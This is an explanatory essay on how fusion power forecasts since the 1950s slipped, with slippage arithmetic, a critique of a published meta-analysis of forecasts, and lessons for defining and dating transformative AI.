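# What decades of missed fusion forecasts teach about predicting transformative AI

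## What exactly is forecast when people date fusion power or transformative AI?

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy and powers the Sun. Fusion power is electricity made from that energy. Scientists, governments and companies have forecast dates for it since the 1950s, but no plant produces it yet, so every date that has passed was missed. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies forecast dates for it, or for machines that might bring it about, and people who doubt those dates often point to fusion.

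Forecasts of fusion and AI often don't make clear which event they are predicting, and the two records can't be compared until that is settled. "Fusion" may mean a brief burst of energy in a laboratory or a power station that sells electricity at a competitive price. A forecaster can date the laboratory result correctly and still predict the power station decades too early. "Human-level AI" may mean a program that passes professional exams or an economy that no longer needs human workers.

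### How fusion works and how physicists measure it

Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide hard enough to get through the repulsion (Rafelski and Steinmetz, *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, 2026). The usual way to make them do so is heat. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse more readily than any other pair, and heat them to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy and can stay in the fuel to keep it hot, and a neutron, which escapes with the rest. A power plant would stop the neutrons in a thick blanket around the fuel and use their heat to generate electricity.

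Fusion fuel has to stay together long enough to burn. Magnetic confinement uses strong magnetic fields to hold a thin plasma, most often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Laser fusion crushes a tiny capsule of fuel so fast that the fuel burns before it can fly apart.

In 1955 J. D. Lawson worked out how well fusion fuel must be confined. The standard measure of progress toward fusion is the triple product, which multiplies the fuel's density, its temperature, and its energy confinement time, meaning how long it takes to lose its heat. Gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in to heat the fuel, and a gain of 1 is scientific breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) calculate in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that, in an idealised case, a deuterium-tritium plasma needs a triple product about six times larger to sustain itself with no outside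 heating than to break even.

Both measures can mislead. A high triple product at the wrong temperature produces little fusion. An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached a triple product that would mean roughly breakeven in a hot tokamak, but its fuel was nearly eight times too cold for that, as Wurzel and Hsu point out in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). Gain depends on which energy counts as input. A laser experiment at the University of Rochester released more fusion energy than its hot core contained, but its gain was 0.02 when measured against the laser light that hit the target. "Scientific breakeven" normally refers to this stricter measure, which counts all the energy delivered to the target.

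### From a burst of energy to a power station

Scientific breakeven came on 5 December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California used mainly for nuclear weapons research. Its 192 beams delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of 1.5. The lasers needed about 300 megajoules of electricity to fire (Thomas, 2022, *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*). The fusion energy was therefore about one percent of the electricity used, and a real plant would lose more than half of that energy in turning heat into electricity. NIF was not designed to be efficient or to produce power (Osolin, 2024, *Fusion Ignition and the Path to Inertial Fusion Energy*), so the shot, which came about a decade later than the laboratory had hoped, could not be evidence that a power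 plant was close.

The facility has since improved on that result, producing 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 on 7 April 2025, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). This was still its record in March 2026.

People disagree about which of these events is the milestone to celebrate. Osolin mentions comparisons between the 2022 shot and the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Wurzel and Hsu reserve that comparison for the first machine to release as much fusion energy as it draws from the grid, and NIF had reached only 0.01 of that. Even "ignition" has two dates. Hurricane (2023), the laboratory's chief scientist for laser fusion, defines it in *Lessons from fusion ignition and the implications for fusion energy science* as the tipping point at which the fuel's self-heating runs away, and dates it to August 2021. The US National Academies defined it in 1997 as more fusion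 energy out than laser energy in, which dates it to December 2022. A bet on ignition by the end of 2021 would therefore have won under Hurricane's definition and lost under the Academies'.

Net power from the whole plant is a much harder target than breakeven, and a short formula from Wurzel and Hsu shows by how much. Let G be the electricity the plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses on its own fuel. Then

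G = c × h × (Q + 1) − 1

where h is the share of the plant's own electricity that arrives at the fuel as heating, and c is the share of the heat coming out that the plant turns into electricity. The "+ 1" is there because the heating energy comes out again as heat. The plant has a surplus once G rises above zero. Typical values for a magnetic machine are 0.4 for c and 0.7 for h, and the surplus then begins at a gain of about 2.6. Lasers waste far more electricity, so h is nearer 0.1, and the gain has to reach 24. With NIF's own laser, which turned 300 megajoules of electricity into two of light, it would have to reach about 365.

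A plant that generates barely enough electricity to run itself has almost nothing to sell. Wurzel and Hsu therefore put the practical requirement at a gain of about 20 for magnetic fusion and about 100 for lasers, which leaves roughly three or more units of electricity for the grid for each unit the plant uses. The highest magnetic gain in their 2025 compilation is still the 0.64 that the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, reached in 1997.

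The next milestone after net power is a demonstration plant, the first to deliver electricity, though not yet at a competitive price. The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) calls this a "pilot plant". It would have to supply at least 50 megawatts of net electricity, at first for three hours at a stretch, and later run long enough for neutrons to wear out its inner parts and for operators to replace them. A commercial plant, of perhaps 100 to 500 megawatts, must do all this and also compete on price with nuclear fission, gas with carbon capture, and renewables with storage.

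The same study shows how much the choice of event matters. It forecast that the pilot plant would run between 2035 and 2040. The first commercial plants would follow in the 2040s and wide use around mid-century, SciTechDaily reported. The forecast could reasonably be summarized as either "fusion by 2040" or "fusion by 2050."

### The same trouble with AI

AI has no equivalent of the joule, so the events people forecast are harder to define than fusion's. This section covers them from narrowest to broadest.

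Human-level performance on tests is the easiest to check. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. But AI systems often score near the maximum on leading tests within two years of the tests' release, after which the tests no longer measure progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND.

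Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", without specifying what counts as most. Other writers use a much harder standard, comparing AI with the best human experts instead of typical workers.

Automation of AI research means systems that do all or nearly all of the work of building better AI. Such systems could make every later event happen sooner. Fusion has no equivalent, because a reactor that reaches breakeven does not design the next one.

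Full automation of work means that machines can take over every human job. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who used it in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some later forecasters have made this measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

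In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median estimate gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labor, the median was 2116. It is hard to see why machines that were better at every task would need another 69 years to do every job, and Sarma and colleagues list the gap among the effects of question wording. Their review also describes "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's name for the 2047 event, in two different ways. One is outperforming people at every task, which is the definition the 2047 date refers to, and the other is doing most human professions about as well as a typical person.

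A forecast may also refer to a capability existing in a company's laboratory, to people using it widely, or to the economy visibly changing as a result. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, and economists when the economy will change. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The time between these stages varies. American factories took two to four decades to show productivity gains from electric power, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

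### What a usable forecast contains

To be marked right or wrong later, a forecast must name an event, a date, a probability and the conditions under which it holds. Most public statements lack at least one of these. At the press conference on the 2022 shot, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said that "with concerted effort of investment" a few decades of research could "put us in a position to build a power plant". The event is being ready to start building, the date is "a few decades", the probability is "probably", and the condition is an unstated amount of money. This was a sensible thing to say to reporters, but nobody will ever be able to show that it was wrong.

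Budil's estimate is a conditional forecast, meaning the date holds only if a stated condition, such as a budget, is met. The National Academies' date for the pilot plant is also conditional. The American Nuclear Society reported in *A new goal for fusion* that it depended on coordinated federal and private investment "made now". If the money does not come, a missed date is weak evidence that the forecaster misjudged the physics, but a vague condition can excuse almost any miss.

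Forecasting websites define their terms more strictly because they have to settle their questions. Metaculus, where a large crowd of volunteers estimates the dates of future events, specifies in advance what would count as AGI. This makes the question narrower, and the criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. A lower bar leads to earlier dates, so Metaculus's forecasts are not directly comparable with the survey's.

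### Forecast distance and slippage

Suppose someone in year t predicts an event for year D. The forecast distance d is the gap between them:

d = D − t

A prediction made in 2000 for 2030 has a distance d of 30 years. If the same person predicts again in later years, let s be the change in d, in years, per calendar year. Since D = t + d and t rises by one each year, the predicted date D moves by 1 + s years per year, which is the slippage rate. The table shows three imaginary forecasters who all predicted 2030 in 2000.

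| What happens | Answer in 2010 | Distance in 2010 | s | Slippage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date holds | 2030 | 20 years | −1 | 0 |
| Always 30 years away | 2040 | 30 years | 0 | 1 |
| The date moves closer | 2020 | 10 years | −2 | −1 |

When s is −1, the forecast date stays fixed as time passes. When s is 0, the date moves back a year every year, as in the old joke about fusion. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (Xie, 2024) gives the joke as "thirty years away", while Osolin gives it as twenty. Actual forecasts may have behaved differently. When s is below −1, the forecast date keeps moving earlier.

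Values between −1 and 0 are easy to overlook and probably matter more in practice than the joke does. If s is −0.5, the date slips by six months every year but the distance still shrinks, so something first forecast to be 30 years away arrives after 60. A record of slipping dates is therefore compatible with the event eventually happening, and if the rate of slippage stays constant, it gives a rough idea of when.

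Forecasts of AGI have lately moved the other way. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The distance fell from 50 years to 7 in six years, so s was about −7 and the slippage rate about −6, meaning that the expected date moved about six years earlier each year. That pace cannot last long, because the distance would reach zero within about a year. The surveys moved in the same direction between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047 for "every task" and from 2164 to 2116 for full automation.

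Slippage measures how opinion changes, not how accurate it is, so a date that never moves can be as wrong as one that moves every year. The rate is also meaningless if the event being forecast changes between one answer and the next, for example from a demonstration plant to a commercial one.

Judging a new forecast by old ones requires a reference class, the set of past cases to compare it with. If fusion is the only case, the comparison rests on a single technology, one that people remember largely because its forecast dates were wrong. The same AI forecast may look quite different if the class also includes fission power, which did arrive, or the electrification of factories.

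## How far off have fusion forecasts been since the 1950s?

Fusion power is now 51 years overdue by its earliest prominent forecast, which gave a date of 1975. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made the forecast in Geneva in August 1955, while presiding over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. *Celebrating fifty years of fusion*, a 2008 booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, quotes him in full. He ventured that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. He argued that no known science ruled it out and that Enrico Fermi had run the first fission reactor less than fifteen years before. Bhabha was in effect using a reference class with one member, fission, which had gone from discovery to practical use unusually fast.

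Others were warier. *50 Years of Controlled Nuclear Fusion in the European Union* (Vandenplas and Wolf, 2008) cites his forecast alongside a 1956 article by the American physicist R. F. Post, who wrote that some physicists, once they knew the technical problems, "would not hesitate to pronounce the problem impossible of solution".

How wrong Bhabha was depends on what he was forecasting. In the speech he predicted a method for controlled fusion, but Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that he predicted useful electric power by 1975 and insisted that the date was conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project. Bhabha seems to have accepted the stronger forecast, since at the second Geneva conference, in September 1958, he still expected fusion electricity within 20 years of 1955, according to Time's *Monster Conference* (1958).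 In an anecdote in Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, a reporter asks him how much longer it will take and he replies, "Twenty minus two."

A speaker for the IAEA later argued that Bhabha's forecast was true "in some sense", because within twenty years tokamaks had confined plasma at more than ten million degrees and produced neutrons. But Bhabha had added that when his method arrived, "the energy problem of the world will truly have been solved forever", and those tokamaks did not solve it.

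### ZETA

Between the two conferences, many people in Britain believed the country had already achieved controlled fusion. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, used an electric current to squeeze and heat heavy hydrogen gas. In January 1958 Sir John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, told 400 reporters that the gas had reached five million degrees and was giving off neutrons, apparently because its nuclei were fusing. Under hard questioning he put his confidence at 90 percent, according to *Back to the future*, a history page from ITER, the organisation building an international tokamak in France. ITER dates the press conference to 25 January, the day *Nature* published the results, but a minister speaking in Parliament the following week put it on the 23rd, according to Hansard's *Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions*.

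The newspapers left out the remaining 10 percent of doubt. ITER's *Sixty years ago* reproduces some of their headlines, including the *Daily Sketch*'s "A Sun of our own!" Pease (2008) recalls in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'* that most papers promised electricity from seawater in 20 years. Even *Nature* congratulated the scientists on "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction", in an editorial that Austin quotes in a later account. The government was calmer. R. A. Butler told the Commons that much work remained and that it was too early to consider investing in fusion.

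Neutrons show that nuclei have fused, but not why. In a plasma that is hot throughout, nuclei fuse because of the heat, and more heat brings much more fusion. An unstable plasma can also produce neutrons when its electric fields accelerate a small number of nuclei into the rest, but that process can't be scaled up into a power source. A few months after the announcement, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority reported that at least 95 percent of ZETA's neutrons came from this non-thermal process. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, had already seen the effect in his own experiments.

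Cockcroft's claim was better stated than most in this history because he named an event and a probability, in a form that could be checked within months. He was wrong, but someone who is 90 percent sure should be wrong one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence against his judgement. The worse error was to predict a date for fusion electricity from a measurement of neutrons, and the newspapers were responsible for most of that.

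The ZETA setback did not change the forecast much. At Geneva that September, Peter Thonemann, first author of the ZETA paper, said that scientists would know within a decade whether fusion could generate electricity, and would need ten more years to learn whether it was worth doing. Cockcroft endorsed both figures in his closing summary. The forecast still looked 20 years ahead, but now it was only that people would *know* by 1978 whether an economic power station was practicable.

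The American physicist Edward Teller was less optimistic. He thought fusion was possible but would have no practical importance before the end of the century, because neutrons would damage the reactor's materials and make the energy costly. Quotations in this field need checking even when the source is official. The IAEA's booklet quotes Teller's view, but its foreword credits him with predicting that fusion energy would be usable before 2000.

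Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended the conference as a young man, recalled in the same booklet that reporters would not accept "we don't know" as an answer. Scientists therefore said "20 years or more", because nobody could predict what would happen over so long a time. "Looking back, it might have been a mistake to give numbers at all," he added. Hintz was recalling events from fifty years earlier, and others at Geneva may have believed their dates. If he was right, though, some of the early forecasts meant only that the scientists didn't know.

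### Thirty years

In the early 1960s, the plasma in nearly every ring-shaped machine lost heat far too fast. Artsimovich closed a 1961 conference in Salzburg by comparing fusion researchers to sinners who had hoped to reach Paradise without passing through Purgatory, and said that nobody knew how long Purgatory would last (his remarks are reprinted in the IAEA booklet). Even so, in February 1968 David Rose of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science News* that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid (reprinted in Temming, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*). If development had begun in 1973, his forecast would have put fusion on the grid between 1993 and 2003.

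Rose then got lucky. At a conference in Novosibirsk that summer, Soviet scientists reported that their T3 tokamak held its energy 50 times longer than the discouraging rule for other machines predicted. A British team went to Moscow and confirmed the temperature in 1969, and laboratories around the world switched to tokamaks. His forecast still failed. Vandenplas and Wolf describe a new disappointment in 1980, when experimenters found that confinement worsened as they added heating power.

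For a sceptical essay written in 2009, Michael Dittmar, a particle physicist at ETH Zurich, collected fusion forecasts from textbooks and the press to show decades of false optimism (Dittmar 2018, in *The Future of Nuclear Energy*). Only some of the forecasts show it. R. Dorf's *Energy, Resources and Policy* (1978) predicted that a laboratory reactor would reach full commercial use around 2000. A 1974 physics textbook said only that the goal was visible, which is too vague to be proved wrong. P. A. Tipler's *Physics* (1991) told students not to expect usable fusion energy for some decades, which has been correct so far.

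Official bodies were often more careful than the textbooks. The US government's 1976 plan made its dates depend on the budget. In 1989 a Department of Energy committee under John Holdren, a plasma physicist and later President Obama's science adviser, judged that large-scale commercial use of fusion would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) quotes that passage. In 2006, with ITER newly agreed, the BBC reported ITER's view that fusion electricity could be on the grid within 30 years.

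| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Date given | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Controlled release of fusion energy | by 1975 | 20 years |
| 1958 | Thonemann, Cockcroft | Knowing whether fusion power is economic | about 1978 | 20 years |
| 1958 | Teller | Practical importance | not before 2000 | at least 42 years |
| 1968 | Rose | Fusion on the grid | 1993–2003 | 25–35 years |
| 1978 | Dorf | Full commercial use | about 2000 | 22 years |
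| 1989 | Holdren's committee | Large-scale commercial use | probably 2030 or later | at least 41 years |
| 2006 | ITER, via the BBC | Fusion on the grid | by 2036 | 30 years |

Rose in 1968 and ITER in 2006 both put grid electricity from fusion about 30 years away, so the forecast date moved back about 38 years in 38 years. This nearly matches the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. But these forecasts came from different people and covered only roughly the same event, so a single project gives a cleaner measurement. In 2009 ITER planned its first plasma for 2018, and by 2018 it had moved the date to 2025. That is a slip of seven years in nine, or about 0.8 years per year. ITER will not generate electricity, and its schedule now runs to 2039, as Rafelski and Steinmetz note.

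The forecasts in the table that have held up are the ones predicting that fusion would not arrive before a certain date. Teller and Holdren's committee deserve some credit for theirs, because they gave reasons. But a forecast of this kind gets safer with every year that passes without fusion. Judged only by whether their forecasts have held up, the best forecaster is Dittmar, who concluded that commercial fusion will never come.

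### Counting the forecasts

A few famous quotations are a poor sample of fusion forecasts, because people remember the embarrassing ones. Takeda and colleagues instead searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for texts that combined terms such as "fusion energy" with phrases such as "years away" or "realistic", and followed references from one text to the next. They screened titles, then abstracts, then full texts, giving priority to journal articles but also including reports, government documents and editorials. They found 45 texts from 1986 to 2022, and they acknowledge that this was not a systematic review.

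They converted a quotation from each text into a number of years, using the midpoint when an author gave a range. They also decided, from context if necessary, whether the number referred to a demonstration plant or a commercial one. Their widely repeated conclusion is that fusion was forecast to be 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 years away twenty years ago, and 27.8 years away ten years ago, and is now forecast to be 17.8 years away.

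Those four figures look like averages of what scientists said at the time, but they are points on a curve fitted to the demonstration-plant numbers. The curve peaks at 29.2 years in 2006 and falls away on both sides:

distance ≈ 29.2 − 0.047 × (year − 2006.5)²

Entering 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022 reproduces the published figures to within rounding. The 1992 figure has by far the weakest support, because Takeda and colleagues coded only one text from before 2000 as referring to a demonstration plant. That text, a 1989 report from Livermore, says "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". The past tense suggests that the writer may have been recalling an old forecast. The claim that scientists were optimistic about demonstration plants around 1990 and then became less so depends on that one line.

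They also fitted straight lines, which test the joke more directly: if it holds, the slope should be zero.

| | Demonstration plant | Commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance per calendar year | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| Slippage rate | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| R² | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| p-value | 0.21 | 0.17 |

At these rates, the expected date of a demonstration plant moved back about nine months every year, and that of a commercial plant about seven. One sentence in the paper's discussion swaps the two slopes, but the next has them right, and refitting the lines to the paper's table of quotations confirms the version given here.

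Neither slope is statistically significant. If the true slope were zero, slopes at least this steep would turn up by chance about one time in five or six (the p-values). The year of publication accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in the answers (the R² values). For the demonstration plant, the data are compatible with any slippage rate from about 0.3 to 1.2, which includes the rate of 1 implied by the joke. Extending the two lines until the distance reaches zero gives a demonstration plant in about 2106 and a commercial plant in about 2100, although the demonstration plant is supposed to come first.

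The curves do better, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004, and Takeda and colleagues base their argument on them. But many of the points on the commercial curve are jokes. Of the 26 numbers for commercial plants, eleven come from versions of "fusion is always so many years away". One is from a book written "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", but it is counted as a forecast of 50 years. Another is from a chapter Takeda co-wrote in 2018, which mentions the "longstanding quip".

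Takeda and colleagues defend this by arguing that writers can choose which version of the saying to repeat, so the number they pick reflects their own mood. They may be partly right. The number in the table's jokes falls from 50 years (1996 to 2011) to 40 (2014 and 2015) and then to 30 (2018 to 2020). But fashion could also explain that sequence, and the joke was never tied to one number. Barry Popik, who traces the origins of sayings, found a 1990 magazine quotation in which the physicist Robert Park gave the usual 30 years and added that "now, it seems to be 60 years away" (*Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*). Without the eleven jokes, the slope for commercial plants steepens to about −0.60, but with only 15 numbers left it is still not significant (p about 0.23).

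The coding has other oddities. A 2020 text about ITER's first burning plasma counts as a forecast of a demonstration plant, though the experiment has no generator. One 2005 article counts as two commercial forecasts, one of 50 years and one of 70. The 2005 and 2012 editions of *Fusion: The Energy of the Universe* are separate entries, though both contain the same sentence saying that a power plant could be feeding the grid "within 30 years", which implies 2035 in the first edition and 2042 in the second.

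The five demonstration-plant forecasts from 2004 to 2006 average 29 years, and the eleven from 2020 to 2022 average 19. Without the doubtful 1989 text, the linear trend for demonstration plants steepens to −0.57 and becomes significant (p about 0.02), which puts the slippage rate since 2000 at a little over 0.4. So people who write about fusion did come to expect it sooner, though the evidence is weak because the trend's significance depends on excluding one text. Some of the recent forecasts also repeat private companies' promises, so the fall may partly reflect the arrival of those companies.

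Rafelski and Steinmetz published a similar chart in September 2026, with forecasts made from 1986 to 2025, and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They plot the predicted year against the year of prediction, so the slope of a fitted line is the slippage rate. Fusion "arrives" where the line meets the diagonal on which the two years are equal. They infer from their lines that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future.

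The chart from Rafelski's team does not independently confirm Takeda's, because it takes its points from Takeda and colleagues' review, a 2025 paper on ITER's new schedule, and a 2024 survey of fusion technology. Its series starts in 1986, the year of the earliest text in Takeda's table, so the two charts probably share most of their points. The predicted date for fusion has moved later while the predicted wait has shortened, and each team stressed the trend that suited it. Takeda co-founded a fusion engineering company. Rafelski holds patents on rival fusion concepts and regards ITER as an obstacle to them.

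### When the wait equals the age

Peter Turchi, who has worked on plasma physics for 60 years, remembers a different pattern in *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today* (Turchi, 2022). When the research programmes were 10 years old, the briefings he heard put a reactor 10 years away. At 20 years it was 20 years away, and at 30 years it was 30 years away. He wrote that a commercially viable reactor might now be more than 50 years off.

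This is worse than the joke. If the programme began in year t₀ and the remaining wait always equals the time since then, a forecast made in year t gives the date

D = t + (t − t₀) = 2t − t₀

and D moves back two years for every year that passes. The printed record doesn't fit that for long. Cockcroft gave 20 years when the programme was under ten years old, and Dorf gave 22 when it was nearing thirty. The match is good around 2005, when one author in Takeda's table put commercial fusion another fifty years away. It then breaks down, because the distances shrink while the programme keeps ageing. Turchi was recalling what he heard in briefings over a career, and memory tidies such things.

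The pattern is still worth taking seriously for what it would reveal about a forecaster. Suppose that all you know about a project is its age A, and that you have no idea what fraction of its full course is behind it. Treat every fraction between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The remaining wait is longer than A if that fraction is below one half, and the chance of that is 50 percent. Your middle estimate of the wait is therefore A itself. More generally, the chance that the project finishes within the next r years is

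r / (A + r)

Forecasters who always predict that fusion will take as many more years as the programme has already run are behaving as if they knew only its age. If they understood the remaining work, their estimates of the time left would shrink as tasks were finished, and their predicted dates would stay roughly the same.

The formula also gives a crude baseline for today's forecasts. If the programme dates from 1951, when the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov proposed a major effort, A is 75. The chance of fusion power is then 12 percent within ten years, 25 percent by 2051 and 50 percent by 2101. The baseline assumes that fusion power will arrive eventually and ignores everything physicists have learned, so a well-informed forecaster should be able to beat it.

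According to Turchi, engineers used to joke that electric rocket propulsion, like fusion, was always 30 years away, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He thinks it succeeded because engineers could quickly build and test new versions, which gave them a measure of progress other than elapsed time. Fusion experiments have been too large and expensive for that, but Turchi, who works for a fusion start-up, sees some hope in companies like his whose designs would be smaller.

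### Where scientists stand in 2026

Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, is among the optimists. In his undated essay *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, he blames the long delay mainly on too little funding and says that the field now talks of a "decadal timescale". He means that there is a credible path to pilot plants, given sustained investment and technical progress, but he does not promise fusion in ten years. Rafelski and Steinmetz scorn ITER but make a bolder forecast. They would be surprised if no fusion reactor unrelated to ITER were running before 2039.

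In May 2026 four specialists answered Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, and Gizmodo told them they didn't have to guess a date. Tammy Ma, who leads Livermore's fusion energy institute, expects development to take a long time and thinks fusion is worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five". Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California gave no date and named materials as the biggest obstacle. Only Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, gave a clear forecast. He thinks that within ten years a machine will probably produce more energy than all its equipment consumes, with large-scale deployment to follow.

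The fourth was Takeda, who repeated that "now scientists believe fusion energy is only 17.8 years away". That figure dates from 2022, when it implied fusion energy by about 2040, but quoted unchanged in 2026 it implies 2044.

Holdren, the most prominent sceptic, writes in *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated January 2026) that he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. He thinks the problems beyond energy breakeven are not much easier than breakeven itself. He favours continued research and very much hopes fusion succeeds, but he fears that spending money on premature commercial designs could delay it. He says he has not followed the field closely since leaving the White House in January 2017, so he may be underrating what private companies have done since then.

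Holdren and Paz-Soldan disagree less than they seem to. Holdren's bet is about a commercial reactor, so he could win it even if a pilot plant runs in the late 2030s, as the National Academies proposed. His own date has slipped too. In 1989 his committee thought large-scale commercial use probable only in 2030 or beyond, and he now gives 2050 for a first successful reactor. His forecast has therefore slipped at least 20 years in 37, or a little over half a year per year, close to the 0.57 in Takeda's commercial data. The age-only formula gives a one-in-four chance of fusion power by about 2050, so Holdren's bet would be reasonable even for someone who knew nothing about plasma physics.

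## Did fusion miss its dates because the money never came?

Many fusion scientists, including Paz-Soldan, say the dates were missed because governments never funded the research that the dates assumed. Much of the evidence for this comes from a July 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy.

### Five paths to a reactor

Stephen Dean, a manager in ERDA's fusion division, chaired the group that wrote the agency's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976). The group thought the pace of research would depend both on results in physics and engineering and on how much the country wanted fusion and would pay for it. Because need and funding were "finally decided by others", the planners did not commit to one date. They described five paths, called Logics, and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration reactor.

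| Path | What the government would do | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (in 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I: level-of-effort research | Fund basic research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total |
| Logic II: moderately expanding | Start new projects only when money is available | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | Start new projects when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
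| Logic IV: accelerated | Work on a great many problems at once | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | Grant all reasonable requests immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Apart from the maximum effort, the paths that the planners priced would cost nearly the same. A slower path would cost a little more, because the government would have to run the laboratories for longer. The planners in effect treated fusion as about $15 billion of work that the country could pay for quickly or slowly.

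The aggressive path was the most detailed. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in mid-1981 and burn deuterium and tritium. A larger test machine would follow in the 1980s, then an experimental reactor producing net electricity in the early 1990s, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. Yearly spending would rise from $410 million in 1978 to about $1 billion in 1995.

The forecast dates depended on more than money. In 1979, the programme's managers were due to rate the tokamak's physics and engineering as good, fair or poor. If they then chose to wait for more results, the reactor could slip from 1998 to 2004. The planners warned that how optimistic or pessimistic the assumptions were "substantially affects the projected date", and said they could not quantify how the risk differed between paths.

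### The "fusion never" chart

People who blame the budget often point to a chart based on this plan. It shows the yearly spending that each of the faster paths required, labelled by date, above a flat line labelled "fusion never". The line for actual US spending falls below all the others. Daily Kos' *1978 Proposal for fusion energy funding vs. actual* (2013), a post on an activist website, concluded that funding had stayed below the level needed to achieve fusion. In Idea Machines' podcast interview *Fusion, Planning, Programs, and Politics with Stephen Dean*, the host credited the plan with accurately predicting that fusion would never arrive if funding stayed below a certain level.

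ERDA's planners hedged their forecast for the slowest path. They wrote that on this path a practical power system "might never be built", and two pages later that it would lead to a demonstration reactor "far out in time". The lack of a reactor today doesn't confirm the first statement, because there would also be no reactor if fusion had turned out harder than they thought.

The chart is broadly right about the money, except in the first few years. The Department of Energy expected to spend $356 million on magnetic fusion in 1979, according to GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors. The moderately expanding path required $291 million in 1978 dollars, so expected spending was higher even after adjusting for inflation.

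By 1990 funding was far behind the 1976 plan. Eight leaders of the field, Dean among them, wrote that year that the plan "was not funded". *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990) put the cost of the 1976 plan at $36 billion in 1990 dollars, including $3 billion that the country had spent before the plan began. Total spending had reached $11 billion by 1990, so the programme had received about $8 billion since 1976, roughly 40 percent of what the aggressive path required by then. The 1990 budget was about $150 million in 1978 dollars, while even the moderately expanding path called for $613 million.

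The chart leaves out other countries, however. ERDA estimated in 1976 that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union ran large programmes that the US Congress did not control, and none of them built a demonstration reactor either.

### What drove the budget

Robert Conn, a fusion engineer at the University of California, San Diego, argues in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (1999) that outside events caused every large rise and fall in US fusion budgets after 1970. Good results, he writes, led to small increases at best, though they may have prevented deeper cuts.

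The first such event was the oil crisis of 1973. Congress gave magnetic fusion $39.7 million that year and $166.3 million in 1976, according to *Starpower*, a later study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. By the end of the decade the budget was over $300 million. A second oil shock followed the Iranian revolution of 1979, and in 1980 Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which called for a demonstration plant by the end of the century. *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (Physics Today, 1980) reported that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious.

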